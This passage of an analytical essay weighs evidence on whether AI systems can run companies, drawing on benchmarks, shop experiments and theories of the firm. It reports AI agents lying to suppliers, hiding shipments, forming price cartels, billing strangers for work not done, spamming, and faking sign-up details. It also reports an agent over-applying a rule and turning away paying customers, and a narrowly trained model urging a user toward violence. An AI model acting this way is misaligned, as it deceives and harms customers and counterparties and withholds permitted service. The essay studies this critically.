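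The half-price insurance is hard to believe. An insurer spends much of its income on claims, which don't shrink when it dismisses its staff. Suppose an ordinary insurer collects $100 in premiums, pays out $65 in claims, and spends the rest on staff, offices and commissions. A rival with no running costs would still have to charge $65 to break even on similar customers. To charge $50, it would also have to attract customers who claim less, detect fraud far better, or routinely refuse valid claims.

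BCG conceded that no true AI-only firm existed and that it did not know whether one would take five years or fifteen. It expected human founders to define even an AI-only firm's mission and carry the legal responsibility. It was less cautious about the advantages, and claimed that an AI chief executive's decisions would spread through the company with "perfect alignment and zero resistance". Yet the same article listed coordination among AI agents as a significant challenge and mentioned a risk of catastrophic misalignment.

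BCG advised executives to become "AI-first" by rebuilding whole processes around AI agents, trying new tools before their peers, and finding work that customers will still want a person to do. BCG sells help with such reorganisations. Some of the advice is sensible because a company that automates its claims handling well will benefit whether or not an AI-only rival appears.

Guay (2025) borrowed more of the vocabulary in *The Singularity Is Coming for the Corner Office*, an article published by Hitachi Vantara, which sells data systems. The article defines the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human capability, and suggests that chief executives may experience it as AI outdoing them at everything from strategy to operations. It leaves out Vinge's idea that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards, which would be hard to reconcile with its advice on how executives should prepare.

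The two chief executives in the article use AI as an assistant and still make the decisions themselves. Sterling Douglass of Chowly has built five AI agents, one of which turns a screenshot of a software bug into a report for his engineers. KC Estenson of GoNoodle rehearsed a board presentation with an AI imitation of a demanding director. At its suggestion, he cut the meeting from three hours to 90 minutes, and the real director called it their best meeting yet. Douglass says he delegates much less than he used to, so AI has made him more central to his company.

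Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who runs a company devoted to "upgrading humans" for a world shaped by AI, has made the bluntest case. *'The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its title from him and reports his prediction that by 2028 most companies that still have their pre-2023 structure and workforce will be in danger of going out of business. His zero applies to ordinary workers, since he expects a few gifted managers to stay on to direct and improve the AI until superintelligence arrives. He considers what happens after that not worth commenting on, which puts him closer to Vinge than most business writers are.

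The economist Alex Imas agreed, in the same article, that it is "trivially true" that a business would prefer to need no workers. But he objected that if nobody works, nobody has money to buy what businesses make. Moravec had seen this problem in 1993 and proposed to solve it with taxes and pensions. It is a problem for the whole economy, and no single company can do much about it. Birch will not protect its customers' incomes by keeping one pricing manager, so its directors could accept Imas's objection and still automate.

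### Davis on corporate authority

Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, objects both to what futurists and executives predict and to how they talk. He argues that people always develop technologies for their own purposes, but these speakers describe AI as if it were evolving by itself. Their audience then stops asking who chose to build it and who benefits. Meanwhile, everyday life comes to depend on a few companies' systems, and those companies grow rich enough to escape government control. His examples include proposals for artificial islands outside any country's territory. He calls the result corporate sovereignty, meaning that the business corporation becomes the highest authority over how people live.

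Much of the business writing fits this description. Kurzweil wrote that people would have to repeal capitalism to stop the progress of intelligent machines. BCG's imaginary insurer appears overnight, as if nobody had started it, although BCG expects such firms to have founders. If Alder's directors hand over pricing and then dismiss the pricing staff, they can say that competition left them no choice, and sometimes that will be true. But the directors also work for shareholders who will receive the savings, and this explanation draws attention away from those shareholders.

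Davis, however, was writing about the singularity as the merger of human minds with computers, not about AI managers. He argues that companies pursue AI because billionaires such as Peter Thiel want to live forever and keep their power. His evidence is public remarks and investments in projects such as cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. But an ordinary desire for profit would explain most of the spending on AI, even without any interest in immortality.

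Machine management also complicates Davis's thesis. Following the legal theorist Carl Schmitt, he connects sovereignty with making the final decision. A company that really gave its decisions to an AI would take them away from its executives, who are among the people whose power he expects the singularity to perpetuate. Owners might gain authority at the executives' expense, or they might lose it too if their ownership became nominal, as in Moravec's account.

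Davis also emphasizes failed dates, comparing futurists with Harold Camping, the preacher who moved his date for the end of the world from May to October 2011 when the world didn't end. Missed dates are a good reason to distrust a forecaster's next date, but they are weaker evidence that the predicted event will never happen. AI has also advanced much faster since 2021 than a reader of Davis's essay would have expected.

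### Can the forecast make itself true?

A sound bank can fail because depositors who expect it to collapse withdraw their money. Critics of singularity talk can suspect that forecasts about business may also cause what they predict. Suppose Birch's directors read about the half-price insurer and buy an AI manager in case Alder buys one. Alder's directors hear of it and buy one too. A consultant reports that both carriers have adopted machine management, and a third carrier does the same for fear of being last. The forecast that companies would adopt AI managers has come true, although nobody has checked whether the managers work well.

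Beliefs about the future can move share prices. In 2001 Kurzweil jokingly offered his readers, collectively, $40 trillion for reading and understanding his essay. He argued that share prices reflected the mistaken view that growth would continue at its present rate. If everyone came to share his own view, prices ought to triple, adding $40 trillion to stock markets then worth about $20 trillion. In February 2026, essays alone unsettled investors. Lichtenberg mentions one predicting that knowledge work had 18 months left and another describing an imagined white-collar recession in 2028.

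Belief does much less to make a business work. Kurzweil expected his views to spread over the next several years and provide a "strong continuing updraft for the market", but US share prices kept falling until late 2002. Son's conviction and a very large fund did not prevent the losses on GoTo. Simon was one of the most respected people in his field, but his forecast did not produce machine-run corporations by 1985.

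The bank run comparison fits only part of the singularity argument. Fear can spread AI managers through an industry. It can also support the capability step, because frightened companies pay for research that improves the systems. But the advantage step is a claim about results, which don't depend on what a company's directors believe. If Birch buys a bad system in a panic, its parcels will still arrive late.

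Adoption driven by fear should look different from adoption driven by results. Fearful companies will justify their purchases by pointing to rivals, and many will quietly drop the systems once the fear fades. If results are driving adoption, the companies that adopt will do better than similar companies that waited, and will go on to hand over more decisions. An industry could easily start adopting the systems out of fear and continue because of results.

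A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If every insurer followed BCG's advice, the AI-only newcomer would face competitors with costs almost as low as its own, and the morning panic on the stock market would not happen. Warnings about mass unemployment might also provoke the boycotts and political opposition that BCG lists among the obstacles to AI-only firms.

### Does it matter who is selling?

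A forecaster's financial interest in a forecast doesn't determine whether it is true. Kurzweil, who sold AI software, predicted in 2001 that supercomputers would match his estimate of the human brain's raw computing power, 20 million billion calculations a second, by 2010. The fastest machine had passed that figure by 2013. Simon, who had no such product to sell, predicted that computers would duplicate human problem-solving by about 1970, and he was wrong by decades.

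An interest matters because it affects how much we can learn from someone's testimony. Suppose Birch's directors think there is a 30 per cent chance that they need an AI manager within two years, and a vendor tells them that they do. If they think the vendor would be 95 per cent likely to say this if it were true and 90 per cent likely if it were false, they should raise their estimate to about 31 per cent. The vendor's claim is very weak evidence, but it gives them no reason to lower their estimate.

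Remarks that go against the speaker's interest are stronger evidence. BCG's admission that no AI-only firm yet existed is more informative than its story about the insurer, because a consultancy trying to convey urgency would much rather have cited a real example. Interests also affect which examples an audience hears about. Vendors invite their satisfied customers to be interviewed, and an executive whose AI agents mishandled the accounts is unlikely to volunteer.

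Sceptics inside companies have interests too. Birch's pricing manager would lose a job to a system like Alder's, and so might the members of its investment committee. If the board asks its chief executive whether an AI could do the chief executive's work, it should treat the answer as cautiously as the vendor's.

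## Can AI systems do the work of managers?

AI agents have outscored people at an exercise that business schools use to train company directors. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from the business schools Wharton and INSEAD had human groups and a board of AI agents discuss the same business case. The agents read the papers instantly, followed standard board meeting procedure, and conferred without human help, using a structured memory to keep track of the discussion.

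Evaluators then rated the boards on eight criteria of good governance. The AI board did significantly better on the quality of its decision, its use of evidence, how fully its members took part, and its plan for carrying out the decision. The human boards lost focus, went back and forth over decisions and overlooked data. The AI board did worse at building trust and showing empathy.

Some of these criteria reward orderly procedure, so agents that read every page and never interrupt each other will score well on evidence and participation even if they reach a foolish decision. The evaluators also rated the decision, but only by how sensible it looked, because no company carried it out. If Alder's board votes to open three depots, by contrast, it finds out a year later whether customers came.

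Much of a board's work is also done before it receives a case, because somebody has already chosen the problem and collected the relevant facts. Alder's directors have to work out for themselves that the depots need discussing, and that the chief executive's report has left out the depot that floods. The experiment is good evidence about an afternoon's deliberation, and it supports the researchers' advice to use AI boards for rehearsing discussions and finding blind spots. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* also predicts that companies which bring AI into governance will outpace those that don't. That prediction is close to the advantage step, and discussing a case can't test it.

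Stadler and Reeves, in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, ran a longer and more realistic test. For a year they brought AI into the executive team meetings of a real company that was making several strategic moves. They concluded that AI was a valuable member of the team because it differs from people. If they are right, a company that removed the people would lose much of the benefit.

### Playing chief executive

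In an experiment at Cambridge, people and an AI model ran a simulated company. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, 344 students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank competed with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, in a mathematical model of the American car industry. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that the AI did better on profitability and market share, and was especially good at work with plenty of data, such as product design. But it coped badly with unexpected events such as a pandemic, and Business Insider noted that the game's virtual board fired it sooner than it fired the human players.

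An owner who wants the highest profit in an ordinary year might choose GPT-4o, but one who cares more about the company surviving a bad year might choose a bank manager. The game provides little evidence about how a real chief executive of a car company would perform, because none of the players had been one. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and later models may not have the same trouble with shocks.

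A different game gave the opposite result. In late 2025 Skyfall AI, the start-up behind the "AI CEO" Steve, published Mini Amusement Parks, a simulator in which players build and run a theme park. Human players did several times better than the leading AI agents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Skyfall sells AI management, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that gap, but it did have a reason to show that ordinary language models need something added to them.

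### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can manage a very simple business sensibly for a long time. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine, and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. If it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. Otherwise, its score is the money in its account after one simulated year.

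The best models now do well on Vending-Bench. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol followed with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Progress has been fast but uneven: Grok 4.3 ended its year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, but Claude Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5.

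For an owner, the top two, Astra and Sol, are almost equally good. A simulated year costs $810 in fees to OpenAI with Astra and $104 with Sol. After fees, Astra is about $380 ahead, well within the variation between runs.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's result. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. But Andon Labs made its estimate knowing how the simulation works. A human shopkeeper who had to learn this by email might earn much less, so the gap doesn't show that people manage vending machines better than AI does.

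Some of the models' profits came from lying. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake and wrote into its notes, as a policy, that it should hide them.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models operate machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it.

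GPT-6 Astra came first without lying, so dishonesty isn't necessary to win. But the scoring encourages it, because only the final balance counts and a supplier's trust is therefore worth nothing on the last day. Alder has no set end date, so a depot landlord it deceives this year will remember at the next rent review.

### Shops with real customers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month under the name Claudius. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius".

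That model is long out of date, but the project's second phase is still useful because it tested several ways of organising the work. By December 2025, Anthropic had given Claudius newer models, a customer database, better web search and a permanent display of what it had paid for each item. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic wrote that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", and thought the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes.

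Claudius also got a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and required reports. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite its chief executive.

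Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they had the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large January delivery of onions in advance, both responded enthusiastically. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Alder would face the same problem if it bought one AI system to run its depots and a second copy to supervise the first. The supervisor would catch slips but would probably miss whatever the first copy had failed to understand.

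Customers could also talk Claudius into things. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded it that a colleague called Mihir had won, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. According to Futurism, when reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got their own machine, its AI ordered a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and went broke. An office full of people trying to trick a shopkeeper is an unusually hard market, but a parcel company that let software settle complaints would soon attract some people who tried to trick it too.

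Andon Labs then opened a proper shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease and gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000, a company card and the job of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the shop sold Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

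Luna said it could make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and they were right. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September, and quotes a reporter who found no other customers and little worth buying. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

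Many human-run shops also lose money in their first five months. No human manager ran a similar shop nearby with the same $100,000 for comparison, so the loss doesn't show whether Luna did better or worse than a human would have. The loss is also weak evidence about the best current systems, because Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models now outperform.

Luna's handling of its staff is more informative. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna spent months warning a persistently late employee and arranging extra training. It recommended parting ways only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own attendance rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

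Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, said "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. The AI, Luna, handles deliveries and writes to suppliers. It also kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking Carson to pick it up. He sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager", mostly because it is flexible when employees need time off.

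Andon Labs has also put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Hiring is a substantial part of management, and the AI did it without help. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) bases its headline on the first two weeks, when the café was still a novelty, so it is weak evidence of lasting success.

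### Starting a business from nothing

In other trials, AI had to create a business as well as run it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) described an experiment that gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them, and Muse was inactive for over 40 hours in a row.

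The instruction contributed to this, because a model told to make as much money as possible in three days, with no rules about how, has little reason to build a reputation. AI managers can also be expensive to run. The agents in the experiment spent about $360 on goods and services, and used about $2,800 worth of computing to decide what to do.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, is a fairer and more recent trial. It used three of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each founded five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, web hosting and a browser. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the businesses could not contact strangers uninvited, and they had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers couldn't simply get from a chatbot.

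All fifteen AI-run companies lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, because it spent little and sold nothing. It followed the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one who wanted a Santa actor and could have had one within the day. According to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that the lab also said this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

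Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 per business. It took in $316 from builders who needed reports on energy rules for their permits, and $338 from two families who needed funeral programmes the same day. Both ideas are sensible because the customers are in a hurry and will pay for speed. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256 per business. It needed less human help than the others, but twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

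Fable was closer to success than its losses suggest. All its sales came from Google advertisements, and 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on one bought something, compared with typically about 4 per cent for businesses run by people. At 4 per cent, the same advertising would have brought in about 26 sales and $1,640, nearly matching the roughly $1,710 that Fable's five businesses spent. These figures exclude the cost of filling the extra orders and the cost of computing, which in Bottleneck's trial exceeded everything else.

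Seventy-seven hours is also very little time to think of a company, launch it and make a profit, and plenty of capable people would lose money trying. Andon Labs concluded that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. That seems right for new businesses, though five businesses per model is too few to rank the models with much confidence.

In most of these trials, the models found it easier to make things than to find buyers. Fable could write a permit report, but few people wanted one that week. In July, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* says the model made several good improvements to the app, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, customers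 walk past the machine and buy according to the weather, the season and the price. This may explain much of the difference between $15,515 in the simulation and fifteen losses outside it.

Alder already has customers, and its AI manager would have to keep them and serve them more cheaply. A model's failure to launch a funeral-programme business is therefore not strong evidence that a model would fail at managing Alder. A better test would have a model manage an established company.

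### What Skyfall has done since July

In July 2026, Skyfall announced a plan to have an AI run a business and double its revenue within six months. People would keep only the legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, opening bank accounts and filing taxes, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

By November the results were mixed. One business had passed the target by more than doubling its monthly revenue. Another's revenue was still 3 per cent lower than when it was bought, Stanciuc reports. Skyfall AI says this revenue has "stabilized" after five years of steady decline and that new customers are arriving. Both descriptions can be true, and a 3 per cent loss is an achievement if revenue would otherwise have kept falling. The third business had been running on Steve for a week.

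People have also kept a larger role than the July plan suggested. These results are therefore encouraging for a parcel company that wants to automate refunds, but much less relevant to one that wants to get rid of its board.

Steve is itself a network of agents, and they have had some of the same difficulties as people in large offices. During a website update, an agent responsible for growth gave the job to an engineering agent, which gave it back. Neither took responsibility, and one lacked the access to do the work. This continued until Steve changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Steve fixed the problem quickly, but the episode is a reason to doubt BCG's promise that an AI chief executive's decisions would meet no resistance inside the company.

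Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more start-ups. It could learn far more from them by handing them to Steve one at a time, in random order, and leaving people in charge of each company until its turn. After a year, it could compare months under Steve with months under people in similar companies. This comparison would still cover only tiny software businesses, but it would test the capability step directly.

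### Titles and decisions

Some AI systems with grander titles than Luna's make fewer decisions. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board as a voting director. SKAI's role goes further than that of Vital, the Hong Kong algorithm that the other board members treated as an observer. But a single vote gives a director little power. On a board of nine, SKAI's vote would settle a question only when the other eight directors split four against four. SKAI might also influence the others through its arguments. Finding out whether it governs anything would require a record of decisions that went differently because SKAI was there.

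NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, made Tang Yu, an "AI-powered virtual executive", the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Such appointments attract attention whether or not the system decides anything, so they are poor evidence that AI can do a manager's work.

OpenExecutive is a parody of AI systems meant to do managers' work. Software engineers who say their employers dismissed them because of AI built it to replace chief executives, according to *New AI Designed to Replace CEOs* (Landymore, 2026). Eight agents play the top executives, including the heads of strategy, finance and human resources, and combine into one "executive persona". The system runs on Claude models, keeps a record of its past recommendations, and is billed as having "Harvard MBA-level knowledge".

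The joke has a serious point, because managers who judge their staff by whether software can do the same tasks for less should expect to be judged the same way. But OpenExecutive's makers also call it a "senior advisor", and they have not published a trial in which it ran a company. The code is open, so anyone can download it. Birch's directors could ask it for a second opinion, but they would be using it as an adviser, not as a manager.

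A practical way to tell whether an AI manager has real authority or only a title is to look at what happens when it and people disagree. Luna sets the prices at Andon Market, and the clerks charge them. When it wanted to dismiss someone, people had to agree first. By this standard, Luna manages the stock, shares the management of the staff, and has no say over the lease.

### What the trials leave out

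Trust is hard to test in three days. A tired depot team agrees to work through a snowstorm partly because of how their manager treated them last winter. The evaluators of the Wharton and INSEAD boards noticed the lack of trust-building, and Carson's habit of ignoring some of Luna's instructions shows what can happen when trust is missing. INSEAD Knowledge offers a more optimistic view, that AI will help boards even with the emotional side of their work, though it also dismisses the fear that AI will make human directors redundant.

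Most trials also supply a clear goal, usually a bank balance, but real owners often disagree or don't know what they want. One of Alder's shareholders may want dividends while another wants to keep the rural routes her father started, and a manager has to find a plan that both will accept. Even a clear goal can mislead, as Astra's inactivity suggests. Andon Labs asked for profit and presumably hoped Astra would at least try to make one, which a human employee would probably have guessed or asked about.

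Crises are rare, so short trials almost never include one. If a company faces a serious crisis about once in ten years, a 77-hour trial has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one, and a year-long trial has about a one-in-ten chance. Simulations can add crises deliberately, as the Cambridge game did, but only those the designers think of, and the worst crises are often ones that nobody anticipated.

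A defender of the capability step can reply that these are gaps in the tests and haven't been shown to be gaps in ability. The reply is fair but limited. If nobody has tested whether an AI can calm an angry depot team, we don't know that it can't. Companies rarely test human chief executives on such things either. They rely on the candidate's record and some interviews, and accept the uncertainty. Several weaknesses that once looked permanent have also faded. Claudius needed constant rescue in June 2025, but by the end of that year a better-equipped version was mostly turning a profit.

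But untested abilities can't support the capability step, because an owner deciding whether to replace a manager needs some reason to expect success. The defender's reply also doesn't address the failures that tests have found. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result is relevant to management because managers do a good deal of ordinary office work and have to judge other people's.

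On present evidence, AI can do several parts of a manager's job well. It can analyse a case, choose stock, negotiate prices, recruit, and run a simple simulated business for a year. No trial has shown it running a whole company as well as a competent person over a comparable period, and very few trials have made that comparison. The capability step of the argument is easier to believe if it claims only that AI will soon be able to do this, given how quickly scores have risen, but scores in simulations have risen much faster than profits in real businesses.

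Unlike the other missing parts, answering for results won't come with better models. When Birch's pricing manager makes an expensive mistake, the directors can ask for an explanation, withhold a bonus or dismiss the person, and the manager knows this beforehand. Alder can replace its AI, as the virtual board in the Cambridge game did, but the AI loses no salary or reputation. If the threat of dismissal keeps a human manager honest, Alder needs some other safeguard. That threat may be unnecessary for an AI that is careful because of how its makers trained it, but then Alder's directors will need to know much more about the training.

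## Why would a company managed by AI beat one managed by people?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best case for the advantage step in his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He thinks people focus too much on how clever each AI will be, and too little on what a company can do with managers made of software. It can copy them, combine what the copies learn, and buy them more computing power for big decisions. The essay assumes AIs that can do basically anything a person can, so it takes the capability step for granted. Patel had only 25 per cent confidence in the overall picture, and some parts of it are much more convincing than others.

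### One good manager, many copies

Suppose Alder has sixty depots, one of which has an outstanding manager. She notices when a driver is about to quit and rearranges the rounds well before the Christmas rush. Alder can promote her, which takes her away from the depot, or ask her to train the other managers, who will pick up some of what she knows. If she were an AI, Alder could have copies of her running all sixty depots tomorrow. Patel adds that a company could copy a whole team whose members work unusually well together.

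Copying also makes expertise cheap. If an AI manager costs $1 billion to train and companies use a million copies, the training costs $1,000 per copy. At that price, it makes sense to give the AI far more training than any human manager gets. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) describes this as turning scarce, expensive talent into something with a high fixed cost and almost no cost for each extra unit.

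But Alder doesn't need a million managers. If it trained its own AI for sixty depots, the training would cost nearly $17 million per depot. The price falls to $1,000 only if a developer sells the same manager to thousands of companies, including Birch, so copying does little to keep Alder ahead of a rival that also uses AI. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that if every firm has the technology, the differences between firms may come from their internal data and how well they reorganise. Patel similarly argues that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but still lack the millions of hours of driving data that trained Tesla's self-driving system.

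Merging what its AI copies learn could give Alder an advantage that Birch can't buy. Suppose the copy at a hill depot learns that one road freezes before the others, and the copy at a coastal depot learns which hotels refuse parcels after noon. Patel imagines a central AI that absorbs such lessons from every copy and passes them on. Human managers also share lessons, but they forget many and never write down most of the rest.

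Merging is also harder than copying, which only requires duplicating a file, because lessons from sixty depots may conflict. An early start may please customers in one town and wake the neighbours in another, and somebody has to work out why. Patel mentions written summaries and direct changes to the numbers inside the model as possible methods. He expects the result to be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". This is hard to believe, at least for summaries, since they leave things out just as memos do.

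An AI manager can also think for longer when more is at stake. Suppose Alder is choosing between two sites for a sorting centre, and the better one is worth $20 million more. If $50,000 of extra computing raises the chance of choosing correctly by one percentage point, that computing is worth $200,000 on average. The next $50,000 will probably achieve less. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, doubt that the returns to better AI agents will rise indefinitely.

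Patel suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive. Google's parent company earned about that much profit in 2024, so the AI's decisions would have to be far better than a person's to justify the cost. Extra thinking also can't supply facts the company doesn't have, such as whether Alder's biggest customer is secretly negotiating with Birch.

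Finally, a company can make cheap, specialised copies by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Alder might use one small model for driver rotas and another for customs forms, and pay for the large model only when it needs to. A human specialist takes years to train and can then work in only one place at a time.

However, training an AI for a narrow job can change the rest of its behaviour in strange ways. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh mention a model that researchers trained to write insecure computer code. The model then also advised a user who was having trouble with a spouse to try hiring an assassin. Alder would need to test how its rota model behaves on many tasks besides rotas.

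### Why human firms don't clone themselves

The last advantage in Patel's essay is that AI firms could reproduce. He takes this idea from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best-run companies have not cloned themselves and taken over every industry. Some companies are much more efficient than others, and the differences last a long time.

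Branwen argues that evolution requires variation, selection and replication, and that companies have only the first two. They differ from one another, and the bad ones sometimes go bankrupt, but a successful company can't produce another like itself. A division that it spins off may have none of its strengths. The company itself may change as its founders leave and its habits decay. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* similarly argues that much of a company's personality comes from a few senior people, and that chief executives can't be duplicated the way bacteria duplicate themselves.

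This is slightly overstated, since restaurant chains have copied the same kitchen thousands of times. They can do so because somebody wrote down the recipes, the layout and the cleaning schedule. Companies have much more trouble copying skills that nobody can put into words.

Chatterji and colleagues retell a story about the Japanese company Matsushita, whose engineers were trying to build a home bread-making machine in 1985. The bread baked unevenly, and X-rays of the machine's loaves and a baker's loaves did not reveal why. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months learning from the head baker of an Osaka hotel, who stretched and twisted the dough in a distinctive way. She and the engineers needed another year to build the motion into the machine. If an AI had learned the baker's technique, the company could have given it to other machines by copying the model, even if nobody could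 explain how it worked.

With AI managers, Alder could open a depot in a new town and run it the way it runs its best one. It could also try slightly different versions of the manager in ten towns and copy the one that earned the most. Good management would then spread through Alder much faster than it spreads between companies run by people. But Alder would be copying only the manager, and the new depot would still have a different building, unfamiliar drivers, and customers who had been using Birch for years.

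### Would cheaper coordination make firms larger?

If AI managers coordinate work better than people, Alder might keep growing until it had absorbed its suppliers and rivals. Knowing why companies exist helps to predict whether it would. In principle, everybody could work for themselves and buy what they needed from each other. Coase (1937) explained in *The Nature of the Firm* that they don't because using a market is costly. People have to find out prices, negotiate, and agree a separate contract for each exchange. An employee instead signs one contract agreeing to follow instructions within certain limits.

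Organising work inside a company is costly too, and Coase thought the cost usually rises as the company grows, because managers have more to oversee and make more mistakes. A company therefore tends to expand until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market or another firm.

Suppose Alder can have its vans repaired by a local garage or by its own mechanics, and the repairs themselves cost the same. Choosing a garage and checking its bill costs $30 per repair, and supervising a mechanic costs $40, so Alder uses the garage. If an AI manager cuts the cost of supervision to $15, Alder should hire mechanics. For this reason, Patel thinks AI firms will probably be much larger than today's companies.

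But the same AI can compare garages and check their bills. If it reduces the cost of using the garage to $5, Alder should stay with the garage and perhaps outsource other work too. Coase anticipated this in a footnote about the telephone, where he noted that most inventions reduce the costs of both using markets and managing, and that companies grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents could find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply.

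Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI to break up large companies in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Small specialists would take their place and work together through a shared technical standard. Linking 100 specialists directly to one another takes 4,950 connections, while linking them through a shared standard takes only 100. The arrangement works only if checking the specialists' combined output stays cheap, and Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that large firms could return if it doesn't. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for such arrangements, so they would benefit if they were right.

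Hadfield and Koh give reasons to expect very large firms instead. They argue that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem to come from human nature, because people communicate slowly, know things they can't explain, and mostly dislike work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. If AI makes it much cheaper to combine different kinds of expertise, an economy of specialised firms could change quite suddenly into one with a few firms that operate everywhere. That would not necessarily be bad for customers, since a large firm may still face competition.

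Good wondered whether a brain, like a business, could become too large to organise. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn a similar question into a simple model. They separate competence, which is how well each worker does a task, from coordination, which is how well the workers combine their efforts. A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members spend more of their attention on one another. In the paper's worked example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

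m = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1,

where y is the workers' average coordination score. If y is 0.75, the best size is six workers. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once y reaches 1, there is no best size, and the firm becomes more productive the larger it gets. Competence does not appear in the formula, so workers who are twice as good at their tasks produce more at every size but do not make the best size any larger. The specific numbers are only illustrative.

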